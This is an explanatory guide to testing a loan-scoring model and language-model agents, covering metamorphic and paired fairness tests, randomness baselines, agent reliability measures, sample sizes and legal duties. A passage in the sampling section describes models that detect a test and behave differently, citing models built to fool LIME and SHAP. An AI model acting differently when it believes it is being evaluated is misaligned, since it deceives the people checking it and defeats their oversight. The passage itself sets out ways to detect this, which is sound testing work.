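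- *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) deliberately kept only faults that were hard to find. Model-written tests detected at most about 30 per cent of them, even when the researchers supplied inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the correct behaviour.
- In a comparison cited by a survey, *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), the best of several small models found 8 of 163 bugs with a precision of 0.74 per cent, so almost all its alarms were false.

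Many generated tests also repeat one another or leave obvious gaps. In *From What to How* (2026), a model tested confirmed and cancelled orders but consistently overlooked pending ones.

A more serious problem arises when the language model is given the system it is supposed to test. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model received a faulty function for comparing two texts, treated the fault as intended behaviour and wrote a test that required the wrong answer. Similarly, if the lender gives a language model the software that stores blanks as 0, the model may write a test that expects approval for the applicant with the blank payment record. The lender should give it the lending policy instead of the software.

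Testers also have to discard invalid tests. For programming problems, *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) accepts a generated input only if at least two reference programs finish running and all those that finish give the same output. It then counts the kinds of bug the inputs expose, because a hundred inputs may all reveal the same kind.

The lender has no reference programs, but two loan officers could independently say what the model should do with each generated application. Applications they agree on can become tests. If they disagree about a plausible application, the policy is probably unclear, and the lender should clarify it before concluding that the model is wrong.

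## Checking that related inputs get consistent outputs

A consistency test requires only a rule about how two outputs should be related, whereas an edge-case test requires someone to decide what the right output is. One such rule is the policy that an address must never change a decision. The loan model breaks it, because changing only the postcode of the applicant who scores 90 lowers her score to 50 and reverses the decision.

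### Metamorphic relations

Software engineers call such a rule a *metamorphic relation*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the model and x₁ to xₙ are two or more inputs. If the inputs satisfy Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy Rₒ. For the postcode policy, Rᵢ is "the two applications differ only in postcode" and Rₒ is "the two decisions are the same". Neither relation depends on the correct decision, so the tester doesn't need labelled answers.

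The tester takes an existing input, changes it to make a second one, runs the model on both and compares the outputs. The lender could start from any application it has received, including those whose outcome it never learned. A program can therefore run thousands of tests without anyone judging the outputs.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a correct system. If the relation is necessary, a violation proves that at least one of the outputs being compared is wrong, but doesn't show which.

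A relation can require the outputs to stay the same, to move in a stated direction or to differ. CheckList's invariance and directional expectation tests are examples of the first two kinds. The lender could use one relation of each kind:

| Requirement | Change to the application | What must hold | Result for the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output | Change the postcode | The decision stays the same | Fails for applicants with missed payments |
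| Stated direction | Add missed payments | The score does not fall | Holds, since the score rises by 30 or 50 |
| Different output | Replace "no missed payments" with a blank | The software asks for the record instead of scoring | Fails, since it stores the blank as 0 and gives the same score |

Tests that require the same output are the easiest to write, but a useless model can pass them. A model that gave every applicant a score of 10 would satisfy the first two relations but fail the third, so a team should include some changes that ought to affect the output.

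Some relations involve more than two inputs. If a model predicts that text A implies text B and that B implies text C, it must not predict that A contradicts C.

### Paired tests on protected attributes

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that the law forbids lenders to base a decision on. In a paired test, the lender makes two copies of an application that differ only in that attribute and checks that the decisions match. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs whose decisions differ. Zheng and colleagues include such tests among the established uses of metamorphic relations for language models.

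Correlated features make the result hard to interpret. The loan formula has no input for ethnicity, so changing an applicant's ethnicity can't affect the decision, and the flip rate is zero. But suppose 80 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B live in flagged postcodes, and half of each group has missed payments, regardless of postcode. The model then declines 40 per cent of group A and 5 per cent of group B.

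The tester can include the postcode by giving each applicant from group A a postcode drawn at random from those of group B. The three comparisons have very different results:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Change ethnicity only | No decision changes |
| Change ethnicity and postcode | 36% of group A go from decline to approve, and 1% from approve to decline |
| Compare the real applicants | The model declines 40% of group A and 5% of group B |

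The first comparison tests whether the model uses ethnicity directly, and the second also tests whether it uses the postcode as a proxy. The tester could replace the payment record too, but if the groups differed in how often they missed payments, the test would count a difference in credit risk as discrimination. Before testing, the lender has to decide on legal and ethical grounds which features may properly differ between the groups, because this cannot be determined from the flip rate.

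Paired edits can also create records that make no sense. If an application mentions maternity leave and the tester changes the applicant's title to "Mr", the lender's language model may respond to the contradiction instead of the applicant's sex. The tester should change every related detail, such as pronouns, and discard pairs that still don't make sense. A name can suggest age and social class as well as ethnicity, so using many names for each group reduces the risk that one unusual name determines the result.

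Comparing pairs of real applicants avoids impossible records, but there may not be enough suitable pairs. In the town where missed payments and flagged postcodes always occur together, no two applicants differ only in whether their postcode is flagged.

### Cho and colleagues' trial

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks. They left out papers that tested only for fairness or bias. After removing duplicates, they had 191 relations covering 24 tasks. Most of these relations require the output to stay the same when the input changes.

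They then tested 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since replaced. The models answered questions about a passage, decided whether one sentence followed from another, rated how positive a text was, and named the relation between two things in a text. Using 1,000 original inputs for each task, they ran about 560,000 tests. Ordinary code made simple changes to the inputs, such as adding spaces, and Hermes 2 made harder ones, such as paraphrasing.

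On average, the models violated the relations in 18 per cent of tests. The rate was 14 per cent for GPT-4, 18 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 21 per cent for Hermes 2. It varied much more between relations:

| Change to the input | Required output | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change the capitalisation | Same | 10% |
| Add spaces | Same | 12% |
| Paraphrase the text | Same | 17% |
| Replace some characters at random | Same | 23% |
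| Change full stops to exclamation marks | Stronger sentiment | 13% |
| Replace words with their opposites | Different | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Different | 39% |
| Swap two things whose relation has a direction | Opposite relation | 80% |

An average over relations therefore depends heavily on which ones the tester includes. If Cho and colleagues had tested only capitals and spaces, the models would have looked much more consistent.

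*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the testing program, reports a test of GPT-4o using a passage that states that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. The researchers asked GPT-4o which geological features glaciers form, and told it to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it could not answer. GPT-4o wrote "unknown", but changed its answer to "cirque" when the program added spaces to the input. The researchers consider "unknown" correct because the passage describes where glaciers form, not what they form. The test did not depend on that judgment, since extra spaces cannot change the right answer.

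### Why some violations are false alarms

Not every violation is a fault. Cho and colleagues checked a sample of violations by hand and judged about 60 per cent to be real faults (their paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another). They took equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so this figure does not apply to all the violations they found. The false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and task. Earlier studies of language systems had reported rates of up to 57 per cent, so the problem is not specific to large language models.

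Mathematical relations between inputs and outputs can be exact. A program that squares numbers must return the same result for x and −x, so any difference is a fault. Checking that paraphrases get the same answer is reliable only if the paraphrases preserve the meaning and the method of comparing answers is sound.

The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. One test was meant to introduce a spelling mistake but turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a model could reasonably fail to understand. A change can also be too small, as when a test requires a different output but the right answer stays the same.

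Comparing the outputs caused other false alarms. For free text, the program used a small language model to score the similarity of two answers from 0 to 1. It treated answers scoring above 0.8 as equivalent and those scoring below 0.4 as different. In question answering, 31 per cent of false alarms arose because the program failed to match "unknown" with a reply that meant the same thing. In naming relations, 24 per cent arose because both answers were correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

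Relaxing the thresholds only partly solves the problem, because a program that accepts more pairs as equivalent also misses more faults. Cho and colleagues chose thresholds that kept 75 per cent of the real faults in a preliminary sample. Comparing what the outputs do can work better than comparing their wording. Zheng and colleagues describe a method for testing language models that turn questions into database queries. The method runs the queries produced from the original and reworded questions and compares the results.

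A relation can also be valid for one type of output but not another. For example, Zheng and colleagues say that replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should not change a positive label. But Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "great" with "superb" may correctly raise a numerical sentiment score.

A lender that compares only decisions to approve or decline avoids most problems with comparing outputs, but it still has to check the rewritten applications. A paraphrase that turns "missed two payments last year" into "missed some payments" removes information the model may need. For each relation, the lender should check a sample of violations by hand, and repair or drop the relation if most of them are false alarms.

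### Consistent answers can be wrong

A model can satisfy a relation by making the same mistake twice. Cho and colleagues checked how often this happened by using data with known answers. The table shows the share of tests in each category. The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because of rounding.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
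| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37 per cent of tests, but the relation was violated in only 10 of those 37 percentage points. A model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand a paraphrase of it in the same way.

The 27 per cent figure is probably too high, because one of the four tasks was to name the relation between two things, and the data listed only one correct answer when there could be several. On that task, the outputs passed the consistency check but the original answer counted as wrong in 57 per cent of tests. On the other three tasks, the share was between 13 and 23 per cent, which is still large.

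In another 11 per cent of tests, the original answer was right but the relation was violated, so an accuracy test on the original inputs would have found nothing wrong. Some of these violations were false alarms, but in the others the model probably failed on the changed input. Consistency tests are therefore useful even when a team has labelled data.

Zheng and colleagues describe programs that look for false statements by asking a model the same question several times. Conflicting answers cannot all be true, so they are worth checking. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned something false and repeat it every time.

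### Separating inconsistency from randomness

A language model can give different answers to identical prompts, so a changed answer does not prove that the change to the prompt caused it. Suppose the lender's language model declines a certain application in 90 per cent of runs and approves it in the other 10 per cent. The chance that two runs on exactly the same text disagree is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

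A flip rate of 18 per cent between the original prompt and a paraphrase would be no evidence that the wording matters if repeating the original prompt changed the output just as often. The tester has to measure this baseline rate by repeating the original prompt, and then compare the paraphrase's flip rate with it.

The average refusal rate is not enough to calculate the floor, which is how often two runs on the same application disagree. A model might give the same decision every time for 80 per cent of applications and choose at random between approval and refusal for the rest. It would give its usual answer 90 per cent of the time on average, and two runs would disagree in 10 per cent of cases. If it instead gave its usual answer 90 per cent of the time on every application, two runs would disagree in 18 per cent of cases.

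The flip rate is also a rather insensitive measure. Let p be the share of runs in which the model declines the original application, and q the share for the paraphrase. The two versions disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Each version also has its own floor, 2p(1 − p) for the original and 2q(1 − q) for the paraphrase. Subtracting the average of the two floors leaves

flip rate − average floor = (p − q)²

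Suppose paraphrasing an application lowers the refusal rate from 90 to 70 per cent. If each version is run once, the two decisions will differ 34 per cent of the time. But two runs of the same version also differ, 18 per cent of the time for the original and 42 per cent for the paraphrase. Those rates average 30 per cent, so the change in wording adds only 4 points to the flip rate, even though a 20-point drop in the chance of refusal matters a lot to the applicant. It is better to run each version several times and compare the refusal rates directly.

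The direction of the flips can also help to separate an effect from randomness. Suppose the lender runs 1,000 applications once under a name from group A and once under a name from group B. The model declines 60 applicants only under the first name and 20 only under the second. If the names had no effect, random variation should cause about equal numbers of flips in each direction. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, use McNemar's test for paired results like these. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the test calculates

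(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here the result is 40² ÷ 80 = 20. If the names had no effect, a result above 3.84 would occur about 5 per cent of the time. The overall flip rate is only 8 per cent, but the imbalance is strong evidence that the name affects the decision.

To check whether failures were random, Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 tests that had failed in a first run. Counting that first run, 28 per cent failed all ten times and 62 per cent failed at least six times. If a model were choosing at random between two answers, a test that failed once would fail all nine further runs only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Many of the failures are therefore clearly not random.

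The conclusion that randomness is not a major concern seems too optimistic, because the other 38 per cent of the violations occurred in half of the runs or fewer. A team that runs each pair only once cannot tell these violations from the persistent ones.

A violation that recurs every time a test is rerun can still be a false alarm. Of the false alarms caused by faulty changes to the input, 46 per cent recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21 per cent of the real faults. Every run used the same altered text, so a question about the "apitpul" of Chile was just as unclear each time. Rerunning a test reduces the effect of randomness, but someone still has to read the altered input to catch faulty changes.

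### Repeated runs of AI agents

Randomness can cause more trouble for agents, because a different choice at one step may affect all the later ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of agents' reliability. Two of them correspond to the checks above. *Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task:

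outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. A success rate of 90 per cent gives (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. The score contains the same information as the floor, because it equals 1 minus twice the chance that two runs disagree. At a 90 per cent success rate that chance is 0.18, and 1 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.64.

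An agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent, so the measure needs to be reported alongside accuracy. The measure is also too high on average with few runs. With five runs, a task scores 1 for five successes, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. An agent with a true success rate of 90 per cent on every task would then score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64. Calculating the share of pairs of runs that disagree, and subtracting twice that share from 1, avoids this bias.

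The second measure, *prompt robustness*, compares accuracy on paraphrased instructions with accuracy on the original ones:

prompt robustness = accuracy with paraphrases ÷ accuracy with original instructions, up to a maximum of 1

If accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent, prompt robustness is 0.75. Because the formula uses only totals, it can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, completing tasks 1 to 6 with the original wording and tasks 5 to 10 with the paraphrases. Its prompt robustness is 1, although the result changed for eight of the ten tasks. Comparing each task's flip rate with the floor would reveal this.

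Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 web-browsing and file-handling tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times with the original instructions. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with abbreviations and typing errors.

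Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and even the newest did not reliably improve it on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Where possible, the team set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Some variation remains even then, partly because rounding differs slightly with the number of requests the server is handling.

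Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks when the prompt wording changed, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers attribute this to the airline agent having only a few valid actions, whereas an agent on the web may read a paraphrase slightly differently and start a completely different search. Most agents handled simulated technical faults and changes in data format well, so sensitivity to wording was not just a sign of general fragility.

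Errors in the paraphrases may explain some of the losses. In one published example, the customer has "3 checked bags" in the original, but the paraphrase mentions only three bags. An agent that did not book checked luggage would then fail because the paraphrase left out that detail. The main results did not use this style of rewriting, but a team should look for similar errors in its own tests.

The latest models generally did a little better with paraphrases. The newest in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026. Teams using a later model should measure its sensitivity to wording on their own tasks, especially since the results differed so much between GAIA and τ-bench.

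### Requiring every run to succeed

For an agent that works without supervision, a single failure may be costly, so the team may want to know how often several runs in a row all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimated chance that k runs all succeed is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. For an agent with nine successes in ten runs, the chance of three successes in a row is 84 ÷ 120, or 70 per cent. Averaging over tasks gives a measure called *pass^k*. The similar-looking *pass@k* counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rewards an agent for occasional successes.

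The share of tasks an agent completes at least once can be much larger than the share it completes every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. It succeeded at least once on about 78 per cent of tasks but all ten times on only about 36 per cent. On about 42 per cent of tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

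They also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on each task. It succeeded in 70.2 per cent of runs, and succeeded all three times on 61.2 per cent of tasks. If every task had the same 70.2 per cent chance of success, it would have succeeded all three times on only 35 per cent of tasks. Its failures were therefore concentrated on certain tasks, which a team can identify and have a person handle.

With randomness removed from the model, three smaller agents each still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. The rate of success in all three runs rose from 12.5 to 18.0 per cent for one agent and from 15.2 to 20.5 per cent for another, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 per cent for the third.

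To test the effect of cosmetic changes to the computer's environment, the researchers compared three runs in the usual environment with a set of one usual run and two altered ones. The first set gives a baseline for random variation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all three runs on 61.2 per cent of tasks in the first set and 55.7 per cent in the second. For Kimi 2.5, the share hardly changed, from 35.7 to 35.5 per cent, perhaps because its results already varied so much in the usual environment.

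Part of the inconsistency came from the instructions. When the researchers rewrote them to make the requirements explicit, the GPT-5 agent's share of tasks with three successes rose from 45.4 to 57.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 61.2 to 67.3 per cent. The researchers took the missing requirements from the programs that grade the tasks, so the agents received information that an ordinary user might not think to provide.

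Some runs may therefore have failed because the agent chose a reasonable interpretation that the grading program did not accept. Similarly, if the lender told an agent to check an applicant's "recent" payments, one run might look at the past three months and another at the past year, and the two might reach different decisions. The lender should specify the period before treating the difference as a fault in the model.

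## Setting sample sizes, thresholds and records

A team can't judge whether a flip rate of 4 per cent is good or bad until someone has decided how much flipping is acceptable. For a check to produce a pass or fail result, the team has to choose the pass level first and then run enough suitable cases to support the result.

### Pass levels based on harm

As with expected features and correct outputs, the team should write down the pass level before running the test. The level should depend on how much harm a failure would do. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year and decides that at most 10 may get a letter with a false reason. The pass level is then a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent. The lender might accept awkward wording in 10 per cent of letters.

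*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) calls such minimum results *floors*. An agent that misses a safety floor fails, however good its average performance is. The paper also keeps the measures separate. In a combined score, the lender's good results on paraphrases could hide the fact that its software approves applicants with blank payment records.

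### How many cases to run

If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance that n independent random cases include no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 4.9 per cent. A team that sees no failures in 300 cases can therefore report a 95 per cent upper limit of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Cases needed if none may fail | Cases needed if one may fail |
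|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Allowing one failure takes more cases but is less likely to reject a good model. A model that fails on 0.1 per cent of cases would have a 26 per cent chance of failing the 299-case test and an 8 per cent chance of failing the 473-case test.

The team has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it stops at 299 cases when it sees no failures but extends the test to 473 when it sees exactly one, a model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent will pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

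A model that misses the pass level may still be within the limit. With 299 cases and a limit of 1 per cent, seven or more failures would show that the true failure rate is probably above the limit. One to six failures leave the question open, and the team should record the result as "not demonstrated". The team can still refuse to release the model.

### Cases that do not support the calculation

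The calculation assumes that the team drew its cases at random from the inputs the model will receive. Hand-picked edge cases don't meet this condition. A tester may have chosen them because they looked difficult or came to mind easily, so their failure rate could be far above or below the rate in use. They are still useful, because one failure is enough to reveal a fault, but the team should report them as a list of cases passed and failed.

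Near-duplicates make the sample look larger than it is. Suppose 300 test sentences come from ten templates with 30 variations each. If the model handles every variation of a template the same way, the team has effectively run ten tests, and ten passes give an upper limit of 26 per cent on the failure rate. Similarly, running one application 300 times only shows how often the model fails on that application.

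A random sample may also include too few members of a small group. If 2 per cent of applicants have never borrowed, 300 random applications will include about six of them, and even if all six pass, the upper limit on that group's failure rate is 39 per cent. The lender should draw a separate sample for each group it is worried about.

Even a well-drawn sample can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. The discriminatory models built to fool LIME and SHAP did this by design. A language model might detect a test from round numbers, an applicant called "Test Person" or a prompt that mentions an evaluation. The lender can add and remove such clues, and check whether the decisions change more often than they do between identical runs. It should also compare the test results with logged decisions on real applications, because the first check will miss any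 clues that the model uses but the lender hasn't thought of.

### Running many tests at once

A test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nothing is wrong. If the lender tests 40 relations at this level on a sound model, it will get two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 per cent.

One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent level by the number of tests. Each relation must then reach the 0.125 per cent level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 per cent but makes real faults harder to detect. When new cases are easy to get, retesting only the flagged relations on fresh cases is probably better. A second test at the 5 per cent level would reduce the expected number of false alarms from two to 0.1.

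Neither remedy is needed for a rule that must hold every time. If a postcode changes even one of the loan formula's decisions, the formula violates the lender's policy, however many other rules the lender tested.

### Comparing two versions with McNemar's test

When a team runs two versions of a model on the same cases, it should compare them case by case. Suppose the lender tries an old and a new version on 1,000 past applications with known outcomes:

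| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 880 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 40 |

Accuracy rises from 91 to 93 per cent. McNemar's test, which appeared earlier for flips between two names, ignores the 920 cases on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 80 cases would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The test divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum:

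(50 − 30)² ÷ 80 = 5.0

This exceeds the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. A test that treated the two results as coming from separate samples of 1,000 would give only about 2.7 and fail to detect the improvement.

The formula is unreliable when few cases differ. Five changes that all favour the new version also give 5.0, but five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25 per cent of the time. If fewer than about 25 cases differ, the team should calculate the coin-toss probability directly.

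The lender should also read the 30 applications that the new version got wrong and the old one got right. If most of them are wrongful refusals of applicants from one group, the new version may fall below a floor even though it is more accurate overall.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues applied McNemar's test to whether an agent completed a task in all three runs. This misses partial improvements, such as a rise from one success to two, so they also compared the number of successes per task with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each change. When they clarified the instructions for Kimi 2.5, the net gain of nine tasks completed in every run was not statistically significant, but the increase in successes per task was.

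### An order of work

The checks are most efficient in an order that lets each finding guide the next one. For the loan model, the order could be:

1. Write down the lending policy, the features that should matter and the pass levels.
2. Measure feature importance. The postcode ranks second, although the policy says it should not affect decisions.
3. Change the surprising feature and rerun the model. The postcode turns out to change the decision only for applicants with missed payments.
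4. Build edge cases from the features that matter. A blank payment record or a blank postcode can turn a refusal into an approval.
5. Turn each suspected fault into a relation and run it on many applications. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, changing the postcode reverses half of all decisions.
6. Test the explanations against what the earlier steps established. A letter that leaves out the postcode fails.
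7. Repair the model, then run the final test on fresh random cases.

Explanations come late in this order because the earlier steps give the team known answers to compare them with. If an explanation cites a feature that nobody has examined, the team should go back to step 3. The final test needs fresh cases because the team has already adjusted the model to pass the old ones. The team should keep the old failures and rerun them after every change, but leave them out of the random sample.

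### What to rerun after a change

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Retraining, or a new version from the supplier | Everything |
| New prompt for a language model | Everything that uses the prompt, including tests of its explanations |
| New threshold for refusals | All checks on decisions and letters; score attributions with the same reference still hold |
| Different applicants, same model | Permutation importance, error rates by group, the random-sample test and attributions that use the population as a reference |
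| New application form or import software | Blank, extreme and contradictory entries, then the random-sample test |

A prompt change needs a full rerun because its effect is hard to predict from another model's results. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave agents a plan and refined it once, the number of tasks completed in all three runs rose by 19 for Kimi 2.5 and fell by 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

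For agents, Hsu and colleagues want the record to list in advance which changes cancel the test result and which require only partial retesting. Moving the agent to a new kind of work, removing an important safeguard or allowing actions with more serious consequences normally cancels the result. The lender's agent would therefore need new tests before it could pay out loans as well as assess them. They also mention a stricter option, in which every result expires after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it.

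### What to record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting feature attributions. The lender could complete it as follows for the applicant who scores 90, using the Shapley values of 10, 40 and 30.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Loan formula; the score, not the decision |
| 2. Features and display | Low income, missed payments, postcode; points with their signs |
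| 3. Reference | Applicant with all three features at 0, who scores 10 |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | The feature takes its reference value |
| 5. Path or sampling | All six orders of switching |
| 6. Guaranteed properties | Contributions sum to 80; a feature the model ignores gets 0 |
| 7. Approximation | None, because the calculation is exact |
| 8. Sanity check | With the scrambled weights used earlier, the values become 60, 5 and 5 |
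| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 66.7 for single removals; local Lipschitz measure of 50 |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Splits the 20-point interaction equally, so it misstates the effect of removing one feature |

For a method that uses random samples, the seventh entry in Sarpong and Commey's checklist should give the number of samples, the random seeds and the variation between runs. In their own example, a tree-based credit model, they report an infidelity of 0.012 and the amount of noise used to measure it. They also disclose a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. The checklist is a proposal, and no standards body has adopted it.

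The checklist covers attributions but not the behaviour of a whole system. In a working draft, Hsu and colleagues propose a *reliability profile* for financial agents. It describes one installed system, including its model version, its tools and permissions, and the person responsible for it. It also records how independently the agent works, its setting, the actions it may and may not take, and the safeguards that contain it. Each entry shows whether the evidence is a measurement, a software setting, a document or someone's word.

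The profile has three levels of assurance. The institution only compiles its documents and settings at the first level, and tests the agent at the second. An independent assessor tests the agent at the third. The overall level is the lowest level among the four parts of the claim, so thorough tests of the permitted actions cannot make up for untested safeguards.

Human approval also needs evidence. If the log shows that loan officers approve everything within seconds, the agent must be listed in the profile as more independent than its settings suggest. Hsu and colleagues recommend occasionally inserting a wrong proposal that is blocked from taking effect, to see whether the officers catch it. The profile doesn't cover fairness or explanation quality, so the lender would need to record its paired tests and faithfulness results separately.

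### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act does not yet require the lender to test its credit model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use, which makes it subject to requirements on testing, data, logging and human oversight. The amended *Article 113* postpones them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in service by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly after that date.

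Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply to this right, because Article 86 is not among the postponed parts in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated text. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so it is unclear whether an applicant can use this right before December 2027. EU data protection law separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions made entirely by automated means.

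The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Comparing refusal rates between ethnic groups requires knowing or estimating each person's ethnicity.

US lenders must state the principal reasons for a refusal in the letter to the applicant, whatever kind of model they use. The reasons must be specific, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Hsu and colleagues point out that the model risk guidance that US banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative AI and agents. If a bank replaced its scoring formula with a language model, that guidance would therefore not cover the new model, but the bank would still have to give each refused applicant the real reasons.
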